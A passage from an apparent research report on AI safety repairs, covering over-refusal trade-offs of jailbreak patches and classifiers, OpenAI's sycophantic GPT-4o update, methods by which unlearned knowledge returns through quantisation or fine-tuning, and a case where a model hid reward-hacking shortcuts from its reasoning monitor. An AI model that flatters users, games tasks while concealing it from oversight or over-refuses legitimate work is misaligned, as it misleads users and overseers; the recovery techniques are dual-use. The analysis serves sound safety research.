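| Mistral 7B | CAST | 67.5 | 91.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama 8B | None | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
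| Llama 8B | AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| Llama 8B | AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| Llama 8B | AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 8B | CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 4B | None | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 4B | AlphaSteer | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 4B | AdaSteer | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 4B | AST | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 4B | CAST | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |

Every repair made the models refuse many more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Gemma refused about 87% of harmful requests with either AST or AdaSteer, but it answered only 28% of the harmless neighbours with AST, compared with 87% with AdaSteer. AST lowered Gemma's J from 0.170 to 0.155, so the repaired model was a little worse than the original at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

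No repair was best on every model. AlphaSteer did very well on Qwen, but Llama with AlphaSteer refused about a quarter of the harmless neighbours. The ranking changed again on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters. AlphaSteer did the most damage there, and the model answered only 74.8% of the harmless neighbours. With AST it answered 94.5% of them, but AST stopped only 62.5% of the harmful requests. A developer can't assume that a repair will be precise on one model because it was precise on another.

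The kind of harmless request that models wrongly refused also varied. AlphaSteer made Llama 8B refuse many harmless requests that had the same form as a harmful one, but few that only shared its words. With CAST on Gemma, shared words accounted for more of the wrongful refusals. A team that tested only harmless requests containing alarming words would have missed most of the wrongful refusals AlphaSteer caused on Llama.

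These results are unlikely to come from a faulty judge. WildGuard agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of a sample of 202 answers, and it missed refusals more often than it falsely reported them, so the true over-refusal rates are probably slightly higher than measured. The researchers also tuned the repairs on separate requests of the same kinds, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A team that tuned only against jailbreaks would probably make the model refuse more harmless requests. The scores on harmful requests are less reliable because they come from a fixed set of 19 rewordings, and attackers can try others.

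### What a general benchmark misses

On Llama 8B, the CAST repair lowered the MMLU score from 68.28 to 68.21, a net loss of about ten correct answers on an exam of about 14,000 questions. But it also made the model refuse about 130 more of the 500 harmless neighbours.

This is probably because CAST changes the activations only when it classifies a request as harmful. Few exam questions about law or chemistry meet that condition, so the patch stays off for nearly the whole exam, but harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones switch it on. An average over a broad exam also hides local damage. If one question in a thousand is about poisons and a patch ruins every answer on poisons, the score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Testers also often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters A to D, so the model cannot refuse.

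The less targeted patches did lower MMLU scores. The drop was under one point only for CAST on Llama and Gemma, and ranged from 1.2 to 21.6 points for the other combinations of patch and model. A large drop is good evidence that a patch has broken something, but a flat score is little evidence that the model still handles requests close to the repaired failure correctly.

Developers still use flat benchmark scores as evidence that a repair did no other damage. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models that had lost some of their safety through fine-tuning, by training them further on a single request paired with a refusal. On Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate fell from 15.4% to zero, while the MMLU score went from 45.78 to 45.76. They conclude that the repair does not reduce utility. Their listed metrics cover harmful requests, three specific tasks, MMLU and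 80 open-ended questions, but not harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones.

Before any fine-tuning, Mistral 7B failed to refuse 23.6% of the harmful requests. After researchers damaged it with harmful examples and then repaired it, the figure was 16.4%, so the repaired model refused more than the original had. The listed metrics can't show whether it became safer or just more likely to refuse requests in general.

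### Five million wrong refusals

J gives both error rates equal weight, but harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. If a service receives a billion requests and one in 100,000 is harmful, there are 10,000 harmful requests, and a filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones blocks about 5 million.

| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | at most 10,000 |
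| Harmless | 999,990,000 | about 5,000,000 |

Even a filter that caught every harmful request would be right only about once in 500 blocks. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of blocks that are correct is

πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

For half the blocks to be correct, the filter's false positive rate F would have to fall 500-fold, from 0.5% to about the base rate π, which is 0.001% here.

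Tests that use equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests don't reveal this problem. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a detector that catches 95% of jailbreaks on one model while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary requests and 2% of harmless look-alikes. In a balanced test of jailbreaks and ordinary requests, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. On the billion requests above, it would block about 50 million harmless requests and catch 9,500 harmful ones, which is more than 5,000 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught.

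Whether five hundred wrong refusals are too many for each harmful answer stopped depends on how much harm each error does. Someone whose cookery question gets blocked may lose a minute rewording it, while a detailed answer about a nerve agent could contribute to many deaths. Five hundred wrong refusals might be justified to stop one such answer, but not to stop one about shoplifting. Wrong refusals also affect some users more than others. A filter for chemical weapons mostly inconveniences chemists, and someone who really wants a weapon can reword the request and try again.

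### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has measured both kinds of error, and the computation required, for several versions of one defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged and added two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To train the classifiers, developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates many examples from it.

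About 183 active participants, offered up to $15,000, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the first version. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

For the next version, the researchers added many more kinds of permitted content to the constitution and reset the thresholds at which the classifiers block. They first set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. This prevents a classifier from scoring well just by blocking more. Measured this way, adding harmless training examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%.

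The new version covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more compute. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. The rise amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and a sample that size can't rule out a noticeably larger increase.

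False-positive rates were also much higher in chemistry than on average. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. In a sample of real users' conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes were partly due to the small classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

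In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system protected by the classifiers. In a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying, and one team found a universal jailbreak. The over-refusing prototype had withstood a similar amount of work, so reducing refusals may have weakened the protection. But the comparison is imperfect because the public test had eight questions instead of ten, and its automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer counted.

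*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A check of the model's internal activations, which takes very little compute, runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads the request and the answer together. A false alarm in the first stage therefore uses some extra compute, but the user gets a refusal only if the second stage agrees. The table compares four designs. A "serious jailbreak" here is one that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

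| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the check of activations | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

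The new design clearly saves a lot of computing, but it reduces refusals by less than it first appears. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. In the newer measurements, the older design's rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.38% came from a small sample, and the two versions of the older design had different thresholds and covered different subjects.

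The evidence that the last design is the most robust is also thin, because it rests on a single jailbreak. If that design were as vulnerable as the older one, there would still be about a 12% chance that attackers would find at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. For the two-stage design without the activation check, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

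Even a low refusal rate of 0.05% produces 500,000 refusals across a billion requests, or 50 for every harmful request in the earlier example.

### Over-refusal in current models

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes several collections of harmless requests that look harmful, including XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject. XSTest has 250 hand-written prompts, one of which asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, too many for people to have written most of them by hand.

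Recent models rarely refuse prompts from the older collections. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave thousands of such prompts to six commercial models and found the classic sets close to saturated. The remaining refusals depended partly on chance. Jordan retried the refused prompts four times, excluding the clearly harmful ones, and found that each model sometimes answered and sometimes refused between 9 and 144 of them.

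Specialised work can fare much worse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design tasks that are nearly identical, except that one involves an ordinary human protein, one a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the 19 models tested.

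A high refusal rate did not mean good judgement. Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more without getting better at detecting the riskiest tasks. For a biologist who relied on the earlier versions, the new one was worse and no safer on these prompts. However, it is debatable which tasks belong in the riskiest category. One of them is to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the first step towards an antidote, so some models may lose points for reasonable help. Newer models have also replaced many of the models tested.

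Reducing wrong refusals doesn't always weaken protection. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines the example answers that developers use in safety training, which typically contain a statement of refusal and a reason for it. Models trained on the reason alone refused fewer harmless requests and showed no consistent increase in harmful answers on four collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. These collections are fixed, so the results don't show how the models would respond to attacks adapted to them.

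### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers at least know to look for over-refusal. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update was a routine improvement, not a jailbreak patch, but it also had to preserve everything that worked before.

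OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had passed the usual tests before release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, and conversations with in-house experts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The automatic results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model.

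OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. The company had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this flaw. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks these ratings favoured agreeable answers and weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would tend to do well in it. This is close to the "oracle reuse" that Iranmanesh and colleagues found in code patches,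 where the same evidence is used both to guide a repair and to certify it.

The combination of changes made the problem harder to find. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing changes one at a time can't reveal an effect that appears only when they are combined.

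OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old version was safer than trying to train the sycophancy out of the new one, because hundreds of millions of people had already used the old version and its faults were mostly known.

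OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let users opt in to trying releases early and giving feedback. The new tests should catch a similar update. But to catch a regression that nobody has thought to measure, OpenAI would still need testers to notice that something feels off and managers to delay the launch because of it.

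## Unlearned knowledge that comes back

OpenAI dealt with its sycophantic update by going back to a version of GPT-4o that it already knew well. Most repaired models, however, keep changing after the repair. Developers train them further or compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and customers fine-tune them on their own documents. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can alter them. A lasting repair has to keep working after these changes, and some of the best evidence on whether repairs do comes from attempts to remove knowledge from models.

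*Machine unlearning* means removing something from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. European law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Some authors and publishers want their work removed, and developers want to remove knowledge of how to make biological weapons. Researchers call the material to remove the *forget set* and the material to keep the *retain set*.

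*SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines success by comparison with a model that never saw the forget set:

p_u = arg min_p D(p, p*)

Here p* stands for the answers of a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, and D measures how far another model's answers, p, are from p*. The unlearned model's answers, p_u, should be as close to p* as the method allows. They should therefore contain nothing the model learned only from the forget set, and otherwise be the same as before unlearning.

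This target is usually above zero. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models about the Harry Potter novels and scored how much the wording of their answers overlapped with the correct answers. The original model scored 59.4 out of 100. A model retrained without the novels still scored 28.9, presumably because its training data included fan articles about the series and it could guess some answers. An unlearned model that scores 0 is therefore further from the target than one that scores 25, and it has probably lost other knowledge along with the novels.

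Few developers have enough compute to make the comparison. Retraining is computationally infeasible for modern language models, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), so researchers mostly work with small substitutes. In TOFU, a popular one, they fine-tune a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then try to remove what it learned about some of them. Retraining then means repeating only the fine-tuning, which takes little compute. But facts from a brief round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from a model's original training. And for knowledge such as how to grow a pathogen, nobody has a complete list of the documents the model learned it from.

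### How the methods work

*Gradient ascent* runs training backwards. It adjusts the weights to make the true continuations in the forget set less probable instead of more. It minimises

log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the answer y to the question x. This quantity has no lower limit. It is about −7 when the probability is one in a thousand and about −14 when it is one in a million, so the method keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent alone reduced the model's score on the forgotten books to zero, but also its score on the retain set.

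Developers therefore usually add a term that rewards the model for still doing well on the retain set:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

A larger λ protects more of the model but makes it harder to forget anything.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) adapts a method for training models to prefer good answers to bad ones. It uses only bad answers, namely those in the forget set, and its loss for each is

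(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's probability divided by its probability before unlearning. As r shrinks, the loss levels off near zero and the push fades. With β = 0.1, the push falls to about two-thirds of its initial strength once the answer is a thousand times less likely, and to under a fifth once it is ten billion times less likely. This slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. Without a retain term, NPO also brought both scores to zero.

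*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the model's internal activations. Developers pick a random direction and a layer partway through the network, then train a few layers so that activations at the chosen layer point in that direction for text from the forget set and stay nearly the same for other text. The later layers then receive noise instead of a usable representation of a dangerous question, and the model's answer may be little better than a guess.

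All these methods reward a change in how the model handles the forget set. Training can produce that change by erasing a fact, which Ren and colleagues call removal, or by leaving the fact in the model but unused, which they call suppression. They class RMU as an attempt at suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, but note growing evidence that removal methods often only suppress. One likely reason is that suppression takes a smaller change to the weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, is typically 0.00001 or less in unlearning, compared with a peak of 0.0003 when Meta trained Llama 3 8B. The retain term also discourages large changes.

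Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but suppose it had been 1949 and the training data had said so. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should be no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. In symbols,

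I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity reveals anything about the other. This is a universal claim about every possible way to read the weights. A single method that reliably extracts the date refutes it.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that nobody asked to remove, because models represent different people and things with overlapping activations. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit this by requesting the removal of permitted subjects that overlap with a protected one. The provider checks only that the requested subjects are gone, so it reports success. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) found that many unlearning methods for image classifiers kept average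 accuracy high on the retained pictures but did more damage on those most similar to the forgotten ones.

### Facts that return

In *relearning*, a small amount of further training brings back knowledge that a model was made to forget. To test for it, Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn them all. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. If unlearning has erased the facts, learning the year of one event should not help with another, but if the model has only stopped answering such questions, retraining on some may lead it to answer the others again, as Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*.

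For facts from the model's original training, this retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy after every unlearning method that kept the loss of other knowledge within 5%. The 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy as a share of the original model's after both had the same retraining, and it isn't corrected for lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. If the original scored 65%, a model with the knowledge completely removed would still show a recovery of about 38%, and a recovery of 88% would mean that the model had regained about four-fifths of the knowledge.

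The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35%. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that benchmarks such as TOFU can make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from a model's original training.

Knowledge can also return without any training. Developers often *quantise* a model, which means rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values so that the model needs less memory. With N bits per weight, the gap between permitted values is

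Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, the gap is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both values round to 25, so the rounding erases the change. At 8 bits, they round to different values, so the change survives.

Zhang and colleagues found that after unlearning with a retain term, models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantising to 8 bits made little difference. The table gives their results for the Harry Potter novels. The first two columns of scores measure how closely a model reproduces the novels' text, and the last measures its knowledge of the retain set before quantisation.

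| Model | Text of the novels, before quantisation | Text of the novels, at 4 bits | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, trained on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original's answers on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
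| NPO, trained on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| NPO, held close to the original's answers on the retain set | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 |

This is unusually clean evidence of suppression. Simple rounding uses no text, so it can't teach a model anything about Harry Potter, and it hardly changed the retrained model. The recovered passages must already have been in the unlearned weights. A company could also realistically cause this by accident if it checked its unlearned model, then quantised it to save money and released it without noticing that the novels were back.

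Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the knowledge from returning by making larger changes, but only to the parts of the network most involved with the forget set. When they combined this with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, the 4-bit model's score fell from 17.9 to 0. But the full-precision model's score on a test of truthfulness also fell, from 35.1 to 0.2. Other combinations did less damage, but some of the resulting models still reproduced a little of the text.

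### Relearning from harmless data

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when the training data doesn't contain it. In an earlier experiment by Shengyuan Hu and colleagues, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. The descriptions shared a subject with the passage, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence structure mattered more than subject.

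They used TOFU and made a model forget ten of the invented authors. The target was a set of questions that gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. For one author, born in Kuwait City in 1956, the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They then fine-tuned the model in one of two ways:

- On other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
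- On questions with the same form as the target questions but about different authors, such as the full name of one born in Taipei.

With all three unlearning methods the researchers tried, training on questions about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors recovered nothing, although their text contained the names, while a few steps of training on questions about different authors recovered them. A model can't learn that a man from Kuwait is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti from reading about a woman from Taipei, so the names must have survived in the weights.

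Yoon and colleagues traced this to the wording of the forget set. Each answer consists of a stock phrase ("The full name of the author is") and a name. The phrase recurs in many answers, so unlearning concentrates on it. They measured this with the ratio

(average loss on the stock phrase) / (average loss on the name)

The ratio kept rising during unlearning, which means the model was losing the ability to produce the phrase faster than it was losing the names. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restores the phrase, and the names come back with it.

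To fix this, they had another language model paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, so that no single phrase dominated. The ratio then settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names did not come back in the same relearning test. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. These results are encouraging, but rigid question-and-answer pairs about invented people probably exaggerate the effect of sentence structure, and an attacker who knew about the paraphrasing could look for other ways to bring the names back.

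Other studies disagree about which harmless data is enough to restore unlearned knowledge. For methods that misdirect internal representations, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery from a few samples of forgotten or related text, but no recovery from irrelevant text. A forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes fine-tuning six unlearned models on school mathematics problems, which raised the scores of five on a test of dangerous knowledge. However, only 40 to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, and the rest contradicted themselves or were barely coherent. The unlearning method probably matters as much as the data. A company that sells fine-tuning could reject training data about forbidden subjects, but it can hardly reject all data whose sentence structure might restore the knowledge.

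Newer methods have the same weakness. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes a method that alternates between repairing the model's performance on the retain set and making it unsure about the forget set, and stops once it is unsure enough. On TOFU, two standard jailbreak prompts extracted a forgotten answer only about 2.5% of the time. But after one round of fine-tuning on the forget set, BLADE's overall score fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for the competing method PDU. These averages cover two model sizes and three forget sets, with one run of each.

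BLADE trains only a small add-on and leaves the original weights frozen. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list this as a convenience, because a developer can switch off the add-on and recover the original model. But the forgotten knowledge is still in the original weights, so anyone who receives the add-on as a separate file can recover that knowledge by switching the add-on off, without any attack.

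BLADE's overall score also departs from the usual standard of success, which is to match a model retrained without the forgotten data. The score rises as overlap with the forgotten answers falls, even below the retrained model's level. As a result, when the forget set was 10% of the authors, BLADE's smaller model scored 0.803 and a model retrained without those authors scored 0.677. BLADE's overlap was 0.04, and it sometimes answers in meaningless symbols. The retrained model's overlap was 0.38, since a model that has never heard of an author can still answer in a sensible sentence and get some words right.

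### When the test teaches the answer

A model that states a supposedly unlearned fact during a test may have learned it from the test, so the answer alone doesn't prove that unlearning failed. If the test involves fine-tuning, even a model that had never seen the forget set would learn from it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests give the model so much new information that they re-teach it. They argue that current tests can make unlearning look either better or worse than it is, and recommend that tests give the model as little new information as possible.

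The objection applies to BLADE's relearning test, which trained each model on the same answers it was then tested on. Part of the 69% fall would probably have happened to any model. The comparison with PDU shows that neither method resists this kind of retraining, but it doesn't show how much knowledge remained after either method was applied.

Attacks with *soft tokens* are an even clearer example. A language model turns each piece of a prompt into a vector, often a list of 4,096 numbers. An auditor with access to the model can append vectors (the soft tokens) directly instead of adding words, then adjust their numbers until the model produces a chosen answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this on models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors, models that had then unlearned some of them, and models that had never been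 taught about any. About three soft tokens were enough for every group, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Three tokens of 4,096 numbers each give the auditor more than 12,000 numbers to adjust, easily enough to encode an answer the auditor already knows. Without testing the models that had never been taught about the authors, an auditor would have concluded that every unlearning method had failed.

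The evidence that knowledge survived is therefore the difference between two models after the same test:

(recovery in the unlearned model) − (recovery in a model that never saw the data)

The difference was close to zero with soft tokens, but *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found a large one in image classifiers that had been made to forget particular training pictures. Accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%, then returned to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on only the retained pictures. A classifier retrained without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%.

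This control is rarely affordable for knowledge from a large model's original training. Deeb and Roger instead choose facts that don't help a model work out the others. They checked this for the invented birthdays by giving the same retraining to a model that had never been taught them. That model reached at most 31.2% accuracy, not far above guessing. Real facts are harder to separate, and the approach may be impossible for a skill such as programming, since learning some of it helps with the rest.

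They also checked that their test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze that half, so it still held the facts, and trained the other half to conceal some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The test may still miss knowledge hidden in other ways. If a model suppressed each fact in a different part of its network, restoring some facts might not restore the others.

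A model that relearns little has not necessarily forgotten. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), researchers tried to restore dangerous knowledge in 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general abilities. Testers therefore have to measure those abilities too.

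Sometimes an attack fails to recover unlearned knowledge because it is too weak. When Ha and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on a few pictures from the forgotten class, most did not recover. But the networks still grouped pictures of that class together internally. The researchers averaged the internal features of a few such pictures and put the average into the final layer to represent the class. This restored the lost accuracy, sometimes with only one picture.

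Relearning tests are improving. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence, tests it using Deeb and Roger's split of the facts, and also measures general knowledge. This is a much better test than asking about the unlearned facts again, though it still covers only one way of recovering the knowledge.

Suppression may be enough if a company keeps its weights private and no user can reach the suppressed fact, but the company then has to test again whenever it quantises or retrains the model. Suppression is much less useful for a published model, because anyone who downloads it can quantise or retrain it. Ren and colleagues also note that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to control the model's output.

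### Models that never learned the material

Developers can also leave the material out from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

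The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times what earlier defences, added after training, had withstood. Deeb and Roger retrained on only 628 questions, repeated up to six times. The filtered models also did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues had trained both kinds of model, so they had the control that most unlearning studies lack.

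The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it. With enough further training, a filtered model would presumably learn the material too. Filtering also can't repair an existing model, and it works better for knowledge that appears in recognisable documents than for habits such as flattery, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

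A filter also has to find the dangerous documents. The claim that none remain in the training data is universal too, though people can search the data because it is finite. Filters make mistakes, and larger models need fewer examples to learn the same material. In December 2025, Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *selective gradient masking*, which tolerates some mistakes. Developers reserve part of the network for the unwanted subject and let documents labelled with that subject change only the reserved weights. After training, they set those weights to zero. Documents that the labelling missed tend to affect the reserved weights as well, so this step also removes some of what the model learned from them.

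The researchers used this method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, the method gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after RMU. As with filtering, developers have to decide what to remove before they train the model.

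In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, published in June 2025, Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues trained a model that had learned unwanted material to imitate one that never had. Its answers came to resemble the other model's, as the usual definition of unlearning requires, but a little fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back. Matching the answers of a model that never learned the material is therefore not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

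When the student was instead a new network with random weights, it learned to answer like the unlearned model but did not gain the suppressed ability, because it had copied only the answers. Training a new network this way takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also tried adding random noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then training that copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise made the forgetting more durable but required more training to repair the copy. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting made the forgetting as durable as retraining with perfectly filtered data did, but it took 60 to 80% as much computing.

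## Training that hides a failure instead of removing it

Researchers who test unlearning know which facts a model should have lost, so they can ask the model about them. Alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as intended, usually targets a habit, such as lying about unfinished work or breaking rules to reach a goal. A habit can show up in situations that nobody has listed, so developers have to judge from a limited set of tests whether training has changed it everywhere.

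Suppose a model lies about unfinished work in 20% of test cases, its developers train it further, and the rate falls to 1%. At least four changes in the model would produce that score, and each would show up differently in further experiments.

| What the training changed | What further experiments would find |
|---|---|
| The cause of the lying | Lying stays rare in new kinds of situation, when nothing suggests a test, and when someone checks the work directly |
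| Behaviour in situations like the test | Lying is still common in situations unlike those used in training |
| How well the model recognises tests | Lying returns when the test looks more like real use |
| The sign that the test counts | A direct check of the work finds lies that the test missed |

Training can do some of each at once, and the claim that the cause has gone is a universal one.

### When the measured sign disappears

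Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied to this reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to get credit for a task without doing it as intended. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

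A model can mention fewer shortcuts by taking fewer or by writing less about the ones it takes, and both reduced the penalty equally. Mentions fell more than shortcuts did, if shortcuts fell at all, but a team that counted only mentions would have concluded that the fix worked. Google could see the difference because it could also identify shortcuts that the reasoning left out. It cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

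### Training on cases like the test

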